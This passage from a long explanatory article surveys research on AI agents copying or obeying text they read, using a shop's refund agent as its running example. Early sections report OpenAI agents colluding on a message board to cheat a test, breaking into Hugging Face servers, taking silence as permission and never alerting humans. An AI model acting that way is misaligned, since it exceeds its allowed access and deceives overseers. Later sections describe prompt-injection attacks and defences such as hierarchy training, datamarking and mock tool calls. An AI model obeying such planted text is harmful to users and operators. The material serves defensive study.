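Agents also cited precedent. In one team, only a designated owner was supposed to write to a shared file. The file disappeared while the owner was unresponsive, and a teammate with a backup hesitated to break the rule. It recalled that another agent in a similar situation had waited and then stepped in, and it reasoned, "We should mirror". It announced a countdown, received no objection and restored the file, and the owner later thanked it. Following precedent was quite a sensible way to decide how long to wait, but the file was part of a scheme to cheat the test, and one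 agent's precedent couldn't authorise another to take part in that.

One agent also took silence as permission. It gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. Agents on the board sometimes restrained each other too. When one asked whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it. In both cases, an agent asked its peers for a decision that was OpenAI's to make. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

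### Why nearly all of them joined

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
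| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two rows suggest that the agents had a common incentive and would have wanted much the same things even if they had read no posts. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent with a task it can't solve has a reason to look for a way around the scorer, whether or not it reads other agents' posts. OpenAI's technical report traces the earliest notes, from May, to the same kind of problem, in which an agent needed a file it couldn't reach and left a message asking others to upload it.

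To help the group, some agents agreed to experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, and one of them reasoned, "We should obey collective". A shared incentive doesn't explain this choice. But several of the volunteers believed that the scorer would reject them anyway, so their choice was less selfless than it looks.

The board also supplied useful information, which fits the timing well. Only about 20% of the agents on the board were involved until one confirmed that a way into Hugging Face's servers worked. Participation then quickly rose to over 90%. Agents that joined at that point may simply have been responding to good evidence that the attack would succeed. But the confirmation came from a peer whose word they had to trust, and each agent that joined gave the next one more activity to imitate. One agent's reasoning combined two of these explanations: "task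 impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

To measure how much the posts mattered, someone would need to compare two probabilities:

$$\text{effect of the board} = P(\text{attack} \mid \text{board}) - P(\text{attack} \mid \text{same task, no board})$$

For the 533 agents, the first probability is above 0.9. The second isn't in the record, because the investigators obtained their main set of transcripts by searching for agents that had interacted with the board. Even a large difference between the two wouldn't prove imitation, since agents without the board would also have lacked the stolen credentials and the working method. To separate imitation from the effect of having that information, the investigators would also need to compare the 533 agents with agents that received the same information but couldn't see what their peers were doing.

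Nobody outside OpenAI can run that comparison on the original model, and OpenAI says its own researchers no longer have access to it. That model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack, and copies of one model often respond alike to the same problem. Since they also read the same board, the 533 agents provide evidence closer to one independent observation than to 533. The model may also be unusual. OpenAI trained it while the earlier message board existed, and unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to it, so it may have learned to look for such posts and rely on them.

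The agents' stated reasons are also weak evidence. *Did the Model Use That?* showed that a model may not mention what influenced it, so imitation could easily be missing from the table. The investigators also had no time to check the AI model's sorting carefully.

That AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the reading because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing, though they didn't measure how often. In one case an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. This part of the investigation is the most like the shop's case, because the model's job was to summarise a record of someone else's work, and nobody in that record was talking to it.

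### Answers on an old wiki

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues published on collusion.wiki in September 2026, describes about 18,000 public posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on a 25-year-old German-language wiki that had been edited only 20 times in the previous decade. The researchers believe these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

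The agents were working on timed sets of questions that required web searches. In one example, an agent had nearly 16 minutes for the first question and then, after a long break, only 65 seconds for a follow-up. An agent that found the answer on the wiki could save most of that time. The first successful posts, on 24 May, were lists of useful links. From 16 June the agents addressed one another directly, asked for answers and pooled their results. Activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, a day after visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on the site.

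Useful information and a common incentive could explain nearly all of this, even if no agent mistook another's answer for its own or treated it as an order. It is harder to tell whether the readers trusted the answers too much, because Von Arx and colleagues could see what agents wrote but not their reasoning. A later agent might have copied an answer, checked it first or ignored it. The closest thing to a visible effect came on 20 June, when one agent posted a way round a network restriction and another reported 14 minutes later that it had worked. That report is a claim in a post, and the transcript of the agent that made it isn't public.

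### Shared habits on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a version of Reddit for AI agents, which post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts. The agents there have no impossible test to pass, so it might seem a better place to look for imitation. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (*Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, 2026) counted 4.19 million posts by 6 October and 184,909 agents that had posted or commented. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 around the launch and has since fallen by more than 90%.

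Two studies of Moltbook's early weeks seem to disagree about whether its agents influence one another. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents converge on the norms of their communities and drift away from their stated personas. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports that agents hardly adapt to one another.

| | Feng and colleagues | Li, Li and Zhou |
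|---|---|---|
| Period | 27 January to 28 February | Launch to 8 February |
| Posts | 1,044,201 | 290,251 |
| Mass-produced posts | Included, with one token-trading format making up 57.2% of all posts | Removed if repeated more than 1,000 times |
| Test for shared norms or influence | Do posts in a submolt form recurring patterns? | Do an agent's posts move towards a post it commented on? |
| Test for the effect of votes | Do posts match the agent's persona less after its most popular post? | Do posts move towards the agent's own popular posts? |

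To look for norms, Feng and colleagues grouped posts with similar meanings in each of 189 submolts. They then showed a language model the ten most typical posts from each group and asked whether they followed a clear norm. The model found a clear norm in at least one group in 130 of the submolts. This shows that posts in a community often look alike, but not that they became more alike as agents read them. In a community for introductions, for example, the posts would be similar from the first day.

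The evidence that agents objected to other agents' behaviour is more direct. When the token-trading posts flooded the site, agents in communities on other topics wrote 886 posts about them, and 305 of those were complaints. These agents had plainly read what others were posting.

To measure persona drift, the researchers compared 9,214 agents' posts with the agents' descriptions of themselves. Average similarity fell from 0.345 before an agent's most upvoted post to 0.256 after it. However, the descriptions had never predicted the posts very well. Only 5.83% of posts scored above a similarity threshold that 5% of posts and comments exceeded when paired with randomly chosen agents' descriptions. Similarity also declined over an agent's first week regardless of votes, and the comparison had no control group, so the fall can't be attributed to the upvotes.

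Li, Li and Zhou used a stricter test. They took an agent's 20 posts before it commented on someone else's post and its 20 posts after, and measured whether the agent's writing had moved towards that post:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{after}} \cos(v_p, v^{*}) \;-\; \frac{1}{20}\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{before}} \cos(v_p, v^{*})$$

Here *v*\* represents the meaning of the post the agent commented on, *v*ₚ represents the meaning of one of its own posts, and the cosine is higher when the two are more alike. Δ would usually be positive if agents absorbed what they engaged with, but it centred on zero and looked much the same when the researchers substituted a random post from the same day. Comparing the wording instead of the meaning gave the same result. Votes had no visible effect either, as an agent's next ten posts were no closer to its popular posts than if the votes had been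 shuffled.

Both sets of findings can be true. De Marzo and colleagues cite a security investigation that found about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), these people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. If someone gives 88 agents the same file, their posts will look alike from the start. Feng and colleagues' method could count that similarity as a norm, while Li, Li and Zhou's would correctly show that no agent had changed. Shared training could have the same effect, and *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) quotes the view that the agents are "pattern-matching their way through trained social media behaviors".

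Agents published 356,389 of the token-trading posts on 9 February, the day after Li, Li and Zhou's data ends, so their data excludes these posts. Hundreds of thousands of posts in the same format could equally come from agents imitating each other or from a few operators running scripts, and neither study distinguishes between the two.

The finding of no influence is less reassuring for the shop's agent than it sounds, because it concerns lasting change across 20 later posts, in agents that had written at least 40. The average agent in Feng and colleagues' data wrote 7 posts and about 138 comments, so most of what agents wrote on Moltbook fell outside the test. An agent that reads a ticket export would copy from it within minutes, in its next reply.

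By contrast, evidence about immediate replies suggests that posts do influence the agents that read them, but it is hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues found that the share of hostile comments under a post rose from 3.6% to 13.7% when the post was hostile. The commenters might have been imitating the post or objecting to it. *MoltGraph* (2026) reports that in one community, comments by three agents were followed by comments from others 97% of the time, and treats this as a sign that one agent's text can steer another's behaviour. But agents check the feed on a schedule and busy threads attract comments anyway, so a later comment needn't be a response to an earlier one.

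The clearest test of whether agents on Moltbook obey the posts they read was a post that asked every agent reading it to write about daily life with its human in a particular submolt. It also told them to append the whole invitation to all their future posts and to save that rule in their memory. *Mind Viruses* (2026) found that seven accounts posting at identical rates, probably under one person's control, produced most of the copies. Some other agents also reposted the invitation, but there is no sign that their copies recruited anyone else. When the seven accounts stopped, the other agents stopped too, even though the invitation had told them to keep going.

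## Training models to keep quoted text in its place

The ranking of roles in OpenAI's Model Spec has no effect on a model until developers train the model to follow it. Wallace and colleagues first tried this in 2024, with a three-level ranking and GPT-3.5, and later work has kept their basic method. Developers write conversations in which a message from a lower-ranked role conflicts with one from a higher-ranked role, then train the model to follow the higher-ranked one more often. They can give it good replies to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), pairs of good and bad replies to compare (preference training), or scores for replies it writes itself (reinforcement learning).

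Nearly all of this work trains models not to obey the wrong text. Its effect on whether they copy replies or cite old decisions is mostly inferred.

### From a conflict to a score

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, used reinforcement learning on GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. Their rule for conflicts works through the roles in order, from system to developer, user and tool:

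$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*B*₀ contains every possible reply, and *C*ᵢ contains the replies that satisfy the instructions of role *i*. The rule keeps only the remaining replies that satisfy those instructions, unless there are none, in which case it skips the instructions. In the refund case, the shop's limit removes every reply that pays out more than $50 without a manager. An instruction in a ticket to pay $180 at once would leave no replies, so the rule skips it.

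The formula works less well for the line about the new card. Suppose the refund is $40 and neither the shop nor the employee has mentioned cards. Sending the money to the new card doesn't conflict with any other instruction, so the formula keeps it. Under the Model Spec, however, instructions in a tool result have no authority. A model trained only on open conflicts could learn to enforce the $50 limit and still send small refunds to the wrong card.

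Each training task starts as a skeleton with a high-ranked instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and a short Python program that checks the reply. The instruction might be to include the word "kiwi" or to keep a PIN secret. Guo and colleagues kept the tasks easy so that a failure would show that the model had followed the wrong message, not that it lacked the skill. A language model wrote the skeletons, along with some sample replies that should pass and others that should fail. The researchers kept only the skeletons whose program sorted the samples correctly and reviewed those by hand.

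They used programs as judges because language models make mistakes in that role, and one of their examples involves a quoted conversation. A system message required every reply to be in JSON, a structured data format. The attack was a transcript in which an assistant had already agreed to switch to plain text. The model correctly replied in JSON, but the judge ruled that the attack had succeeded. Training on that verdict would have taught the model to follow another assistant's precedent.

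A second model, the attacker, fills the empty slot during training. It has no safety guardrails. It can try a message on the current version of the model in training, see whether the program passes the reply, and revise the message a limited number of times. Its final message goes into the training conversation. The model in training then writes several replies, the program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The attacker never changes, but its attacks get harder because it tests them on a model that keeps improving.

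A model could score well on many of these tasks by refusing anything that mentions a password. To prevent this, some tasks contain harmless requests that sound forbidden. In one, the system message holds a secret PIN and the user asks for a dummy PIN for testing. Refusing counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, average robustness (the share of replies that respected the higher-ranked instruction) rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%. But the score for answering harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-sensitive questions fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A shop's agent with the same fault might refuse to summarise a ticket because it contains an instruction.

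The table gives the main results in percent.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| Unsafe behaviour, with a safety policy in the system message | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| Resistance to injections, OpenAI's internal test | 44 | 100 |
| Resistance to injections, CyberSecEval 2 | 88 | 91 |
| Robustness when system and developer messages conflict | 86 | 86 |
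| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2 | 11.7 |
| Wins against OpenAI's older o1 model in ordinary chat | 71 | 66 |

The human attackers were 127 paid workers who shared a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type that they broke. They made about 33 attempts per task against the original model and 52 against the trained one, so their success rate didn't drop because they gave up early. It fell further, to 7.1%, when a second copy of the trained model checked each reply for violations.

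The perfect score on the internal injection test is limited evidence of robustness because the attacks were fixed in advance. When Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily. The model's training makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

In the paper's sample tasks, the attack always arrives in a user message. The gains on injection tests therefore suggest that what the model learned carries over to tool results, which is encouraging for ticket exports. They don't show that it also keeps the model from imitating the old assistant quoted in an export, because a program that checks for a leaked PIN would pass a reply that opened with that assistant's cheerful apology.

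### Learning from pairs of replies

SecAlign, a 2025 method by Chen and colleagues, trains on pairs of replies instead of scores. Each prompt contains an injected instruction. The good reply does the real task, and the bad one carries out the injection. SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta\,\Delta r), \qquad \Delta r = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}$$

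Here *x* is the prompt, *y* with subscript *w* is the good reply, and *y* with subscript *l* is the bad one. The model in training assigns the replies probabilities π, and a frozen copy from before training assigns them probabilities π₀. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to Δ*r*. The loss falls as the good reply becomes more likely and the bad one less likely than under the frozen copy.

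If training has doubled the probability of the good reply and halved that of the bad one, Δ*r* is the logarithm of 4, about 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss has fallen only from 0.69 to 0.63, so training continues to push the two replies apart. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model only the good reply. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) reports that, in the SecAlign paper, DPO produced a gap between good and bad replies 2.8 times as large as supervised fine-tuning did.

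SecAlign separates one trusted instruction from untrusted data. Bolliger and Jäger extended the approach to five levels: platform policy (level 0), the developer's system prompt (1), settings for a particular user (2), the user's message (3), and data and tool outputs (4). Any two levels can conflict, which gives ten kinds of conflict. Standard DPO treats them all as equally serious, so they subtracted an offset δ inside the loss:

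$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta\,\Delta r - \delta), \qquad \delta = 0.3\,(j-i)(4-i)$$

Here *i* is the level that should prevail and *j* is the level that conflicts with it. With a larger offset δ, the margin in favor of the good reply must be wider before the loss becomes small. The offset grows with the distance between the two levels and with the rank of *i*.

For a ticket that contradicts the shop's limit, *i* is 1 and *j* is 4, so δ is 2.7. For a ticket that contradicts the employee's request, *i* is 3 and δ is only 0.3, the smallest of the ten values. That may be the wrong priority for agents that read other people's conversations, because planted lines that turn the agent away from what its user wanted are among the most common forms of prompt injection. Such a line needn't break any of the developer's rules.

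Bolliger and Jäger trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 8,700 examples, including 2,000 harmless lower-level instructions that the model should follow. The results are in percent.

| Training | Conflicts resolved correctly | The same conflicts as plain text | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 66.0 | 4.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.2 | 49.3 | 9.2 |
| Followed by standard DPO | 81.4 | 79.0 | 12.0 |
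| Followed by DPO weighted by distance | 71.9 | 84.3 | 2.4 |
| Followed by DPO weighted by distance and rank | 83.8 | 79.3 | 5.7 |

The jump from 24.5% exaggerates the benefit of training, because the conflicts used new markers for the five levels and the untrained model gave an empty reply about half the time. On the same conflicts in plain text, it already chose correctly in 66.0% of cases. The full weighting beat standard DPO by only 2.4 points, which could be chance since each was trained only once, though it also halved the refusals of harmless requests. Bolliger and Jäger excluded agents that take actions from their design, so nobody knows how the method would affect an agent that can issue refunds.

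Most conflicts in training data are attacks, but the customer's line about her card was innocent. *Hierarchical Alignment* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on such everyday conflicts. Its system splits a conversation into single instructions, uses a language model to find pairs that contradict each other, and has a logic solver select the best set without contradictions. Each instruction has a weight, and one from a higher level outweighs any number from lower levels. The solver's choices then determine which replies are labelled good or bad for training. Every seed prompt comes in versions with and without a conflict, which should discourage the model from automatically rejecting lower-level text.

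Yang and colleagues put tool outputs and chat history together at the lowest level. As in *IH-Challenge*, an instruction at that level still applies unless it contradicts a higher-level one. The method mostly misses precedent because "refund of $180 approved" isn't an instruction, so the solver would have nothing to rule out.

### Does the model learn the role or a shortcut?

When Bolliger and Jäger merged the top three levels into one during training, the model still usually followed platform policy when it conflicted with the developer's prompt. They think the model recognised the policies by their wording. The developer's prompt and user settings are worded more alike, and when those two conflicted, the model chose correctly only 51.1% of the time.

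Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Role Separation* that this problem affects hierarchy training generally. Training and test sets put the attacks only in low-ranked messages, so a model can score well by learning what attacks look like, without taking into account who sent them.

Researchers fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model following Wallace and colleagues' approach, then tested whether it treated system and user text differently. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests, such as questions about specific investments. The researchers then added a sentence telling it to ignore these constraints, either in the user's message or in the system message. A model that respects roles should disregard the sentence when it comes from the user and may well obey it when it comes from the system. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 100% of the time when the sentence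 was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system message. After fine-tuning, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2%. The training made the model look safer because it refused more often, but it also made the model less sensitive to roles.

To find out what a model learns, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could pass for an instruction. In one example, the system message asked whether the answer to the user's question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. The user wrote, "What if humans could live forever?", and the model had to classify the question instead of answering it. The researchers then tested the model on attacks it had never seen, so it couldn't rely on familiar attack wording.

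The model relied on the type of task, rather than on which message an instruction appeared in, to decide what to follow. If a user asked for a grammar check, the model tended to do it, because grammar checks had appeared as system instructions in training. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its output hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the model's resistance to system prompt extraction from 33% to 96%, and its resistance to having its reply hijacked from 33% to 72%.

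The improved model took another shortcut by treating whatever came first as the instruction. In one test it resisted every attack until the researchers put general remarks, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction, which reduced its success rate to below 50%. Putting the same remarks after the instruction reduced it much less. The effect also appeared when the researchers changed only the position numbers that the model receives with its tokens, which confirms that position itself matters. Ye and colleagues' role probes later detected the same effect in gpt-oss-20b.

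Wang and colleagues could have added examples for this shortcut too, but they expect that a model would then find another. Instead, they make the difference between the roles larger by adding a gap between their position numbers. If the last system token has position 8, the first user token would normally have position 9, but a gap of 512, for example, moves it to position 521. The order within each message stays the same. Fine-tuning with this gap on the original examples raised Llama's resistance to extraction from 33% to 62%, but its resistance to hijacking only from 33% to 37%. The swapped examples alone had done better on both. But combined with the swapped examples, the gap made the model more resistant than the alternatives did when general remarks came first, and it reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs only slightly.

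The gap separates two roles, and all user text counts as data. An agent has several roles, and its tool results come between its own messages, so the method would need some adapting. Other researchers mark each token's role in its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model.

*IH-Challenge* answers part of the objection. Its attacker keeps inventing new wording, and its harmless requests penalise a model that refuses whatever looks suspicious. But Guo and colleagues also confine their attacks to low-ranked messages, and they don't report what happens when the same sentence comes from the system. That test is worth running because their training brought no gain on conflicts between system and developer messages. The result would matter for ordinary tickets, where the customer's line about her card doesn't sound like an attack and a model that has learned only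 to recognise attack wording has no basis for flagging it.

### Rewarding the same answer with and without a cue

Consistency training suits the problem of imitation better because it doesn't need a conflict between instructions. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) pairs each clean prompt with a wrapped version that adds an irrelevant cue. The clean prompt might ask what 2 + 2 is, and the wrapped one might add that the user likes the answer 5. Developers record the model's answer to the clean prompt, then train the model to give the same answer to the wrapped one.

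A variant compares the model's internal activity instead of its words:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t,\,l}\left\lVert h_{t,l}(\text{wrapped}) - h^{0}_{t,l}(\text{clean})\right\rVert^2$$

Here *h* is the hidden state at token *t* and layer *l*, and *h*⁰ is the same state in the model before training. The sum covers the *N* layer-token pairs in the ending that both prompts share. Both methods made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to adopt users' wrong opinions, and training on the words worked better against jailbreaks.

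A shop could use its complaint as the clean prompt and the same complaint plus the ticket export as the wrapped prompt. No published experiment seems to have used quoted replies this way. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) comes fairly close, since it tests prompting, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on models that receive other models' answers.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models on users' hints and then tested them on other cues, including a wrong answer in an earlier assistant message or in worked examples. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model switched to the wrong answer, counting only those it answered correctly without a cue. Rate matching is a version of the training that uses reinforcement learning.

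| Model and training | User's hint (trained) | Earlier assistant answer | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, none | 49.0 | 79.4 | 50.4 |
| Gemma, matching words | 11.6 | 39.1 | 51.3 |
| Gemma, matching activity | 24.1 | 67.9 | 54.3 |
| Gemma, rate matching | 9.1 | 36.9 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 55.5 | 75.1 | 42.6 |
| Llama, matching words | 35.0 | 58.0 | 35.8 |
| Llama, matching activity | 23.6 | 61.8 | 37.4 |
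| Llama, rate matching | 4.2 | 25.6 | 25.3 |

Training on hints reduced the influence of earlier assistant answers, which is promising for quoted replies. It was much less effective for worked examples, the cue most like a file of old cases, and only rate matching clearly reduced their influence. Some of its success on Gemma is misleading because the model had come to favour answer D regardless of the question.

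The methods also had a serious drawback. Hints that named the right answer lost about as much influence as hints that named a wrong one, which isn't surprising because a model can satisfy the training perfectly by ignoring every hint. Gupta and colleagues tried training targets that took account of whether the hint was right, but these mostly weakened the whole effect. In the main experiments every training hint came before the question, and the benefit largely faded when a hint came after the answer options. A ticket export arrives after the employee's request, so a shop would need to put the export after the request in its training examples too.

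Prompts involve the same trade-off. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, showed 23 open models the unanimous answers of other models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the strongest published prompt made models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers when the others were wrong, but accept 15.3 points fewer corrections when the others were right. Reasoning before answering improved both results, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only on subjects where a model could work out the answer, and the shop's agent can't work out whether a manager approved an old refund.

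### A training set for the refund case

The following training set for the shop's agent is an untested illustration. It uses a $40 grinder instead of the $180 one because the agent must always go to a manager at $180, and a model could learn to do that every time without reading anything.

The customer has sent a photograph of the cracked lid. In its message, the shop tells the agent to offer a new lid first, unless an employee asks for something else. In every version, the employee asks the agent to summarize the customer's history and deal with her complaint.

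| Version | Old assistant's decisions | Addition to the employee's message | Desired action | Desired summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No thread | None | Offer a new lid | No earlier complaints |
| Present | Three refunds approved | None | Offer a new lid | Three refunds approved |
| Reversed | Three refunds refused | None | Offer a new lid | Three refunds refused |
| Binding | Three refunds approved | "Handle it as we handled her earlier complaints" | Refund $40 to the original card | Three refunds approved |

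The first three versions are consistency training with the thread as the cue, because the correct action is the same whatever the old assistant decided. The summaries must still differ, so the model can't succeed by ignoring the export. In the binding version, the correct action also depends on the thread. As in *IH-Challenge*, a program could score everything by checking which tool the agent called, where any money went and how many refunds the agent reported. It could also deduct points if the reply opened with the old assistant's apology.

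A model could still take the right action in all four versions by issuing a refund whenever the words "as we handled her earlier complaints" appear. Two more versions would expose this shortcut. In one, the employee adds the same sentence but the old assistant refused all three refunds, so the agent should refuse this one and tell the employee why. In the other, the customer wrote the sentence in an old ticket, where it has no authority, so the agent should offer a new lid. That version applies Wang and colleagues' idea of moving the same words to a different role.

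The shop examples would also need many products, amounts, phrasings and thread lengths, or the model might memorise the grinder case. Binding threads should be common. In Gupta and colleagues' main training data, about 80% of the hints were wrong, so ignoring them was usually right. They cite another experiment in which hints were right half the time and reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, and those models still did well when the hint was right. The refund set may be easier to learn from, because the employee states whether past practice applies and the model doesn't have to guess.

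### Training on the conversations themselves

A shop could also fine-tune its agent on the old tickets, which would teach it to reproduce the apologies, the missing photographs and the approvals. Something similar could happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the web and agents now write a good deal of it.

In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) tested the effect by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on about 232,000 posts from the first 12 days of Moltbook. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on an equal number of Reddit posts. They used three strengths of training and measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

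| Strength of training | Moltbook posts | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Low | 23.1 | 20.9 |
| Medium | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| High | 18.7 | 21.4 |

Training on agents' posts from Moltbook and training on Reddit posts both did a lot of damage. Moltbook was clearly worse only at the highest training strength, and by less than three points. A language model also graded the models' answers to questions designed to reveal harmful attitudes. The average score fell from 93 to 80 after medium-strength training on Moltbook and to 75 after medium-strength training on Reddit, then recovered at high strength. The margins of error at medium strength were 15 to 17 points, too large to tell the two sources apart. Social media posts in general seem to have a harmful effect, and without the Reddit comparison it would have been easy to blame the agents.

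The experiment used one model and included agents' posts but not their replies to one another. Brach and colleagues also found passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet recovery phrases in what the agents had published. Old support tickets can contain addresses and card details, and an agent fine-tuned on them might repeat one customer's details to another.

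## Separating data from instructions by design

A trained model still has to judge which instructions to follow each time it reads a ticket. Developers can make that judgment easier by marking quoted text more clearly, or build the surrounding program so that a wrong judgment does less harm. These designs change the text itself, the input format, the model's first layer or the program that runs the tools. Nearly all the evidence about them concerns whether models obey instructions in quoted text.

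### Marking the text

The simplest methods change only the prompt. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes a method called delimiting, in which the system message tells the model that a document will appear between two symbols and that it should never obey instructions found there. In another method, datamarking, the program inserts a special token throughout the document and tells the model about it. Even deep in a forty-page export, far from the opening symbol, there is always a token nearby to mark the text as part of the document.

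*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a version of this marking for emails, with a marker every eight characters in the sender, subject and body. Summaries stayed mostly good. Further tests suggested that the marking worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attacker's trigger phrases, and less by showing the model where the data was.

Attackers can also adapt. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites experiments in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences, including spotlighting. Datamarking the export would take the shop a few lines of code and might make the agent less likely to act on the line about the new card, but the shop shouldn't rely on it to protect refunds.

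### Putting the text in a mock tool call

Many programs paste untrusted text into the user's message. Tool results have no authority under the Model Spec, so a developer might hope to handle such text more safely with a mock tool call. The program adds a tool call that the model never made to the conversation history and puts the untrusted text in the call's result. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, expected this to help and tested it on seven models.

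The models acted as judges that decided whether an answer to a school maths problem was correct, scored replies from 1 to 10, or chose the better of two replies. Instead of a real answer, the judge received a text designed to win a good verdict without solving anything. Three other models wrote these texts and improved them over seven rounds. Gros and Gleave then tested the best text from each search on 60 new questions. The table gives the average success rate (%) on the maths task. In all four layouts, the judge's instructions were in the system message.

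| Model | User message | Mock tool result | User message, with a warning | Mock tool result, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43 | 60 | 2 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75 | 97 | 65 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 91 | 36 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57 | 91 | 52 | 85 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26 | 53 | 34 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 52 | 80 | 36 | 68 |
| Qwen3 8B | 91 | 100 | 81 | 99 |

On one task, every model did worse without a warning when the text was in a mock tool result. The effects on the other two tasks were smaller and more mixed. Across all three, the mock tool call clearly helped the attacker in 29 of 60 comparisons and clearly hindered it in one. Warning GPT-5.4 that the answer might be manipulative almost stopped the attacks in the user message but had no effect on those in the mock tool result.

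The successful texts usually repeated the desired verdict and claimed that the answer had already passed a check or that someone in authority required it. Gros and Gleave suspect that models believe such claims more readily in a tool result because tools are usually right in training. A search engine or a calculator is often more accurate than the user. Labeling a text as a tool result may therefore make a model less likely to obey it but more likely to believe it. The shop's export already arrives as a tool result, so the agent might refuse to follow an instruction in it and still believe a line such as "refund verified and approved".

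Reasoning may reduce the problem. Most of these models answered without extended reasoning, and when Gros and Gleave replayed the maths attacks on GPT-5.4 mini with medium reasoning, the success rate of attacks in the mock tool result fell from 97% to 27%. They also tested only invented tool calls, and models may respond differently to results from tools they called themselves.

### Reserving markers for the program

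An attacker can type any symbol that a prompt uses as a delimiter. *StruQ* (2024) therefore reserves special tokens that only the program may use to mark where the instruction, the data and the reply begin. A filter removes copies of these markers from the data and repeats until none are left, because removing one copy can create another. If the marker were END, for example, an attacker could write ENENDD, and removing the END in the middle would leave END.

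Developers then fine-tune the model to follow only the instructions in the instruction part, using examples that have instructions in both the instruction part and the data part. The preference training described earlier has the same aim but uses pairs of replies.

The filter would remove a forged marker from the shop's export, but it would leave all the plain "Customer" and "Assistant" labels. *ChatInject* showed with near-copies that a model may also react to text that only resembles a marker. The strict format could also make delegation harder. If the employee writes "do what she asks in her last ticket", the agent has to act on text that it was trained not to answer.

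### Marking every token inside the model

Markers label only the beginning and end of a passage, so the model has to infer which tokens lie between them. A more thorough approach labels every token before the model's first layer, when the model looks up the token's embedding in a table. Normally, the word "refund" gets the same embedding whether it appears in the employee's message or in an old ticket.

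Segment embeddings, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024 under the name ISE, add a learned list of numbers *s* to the embedding *E* of token *x*, depending on its role *r*:

$$e(x) = E_x + s_r$$

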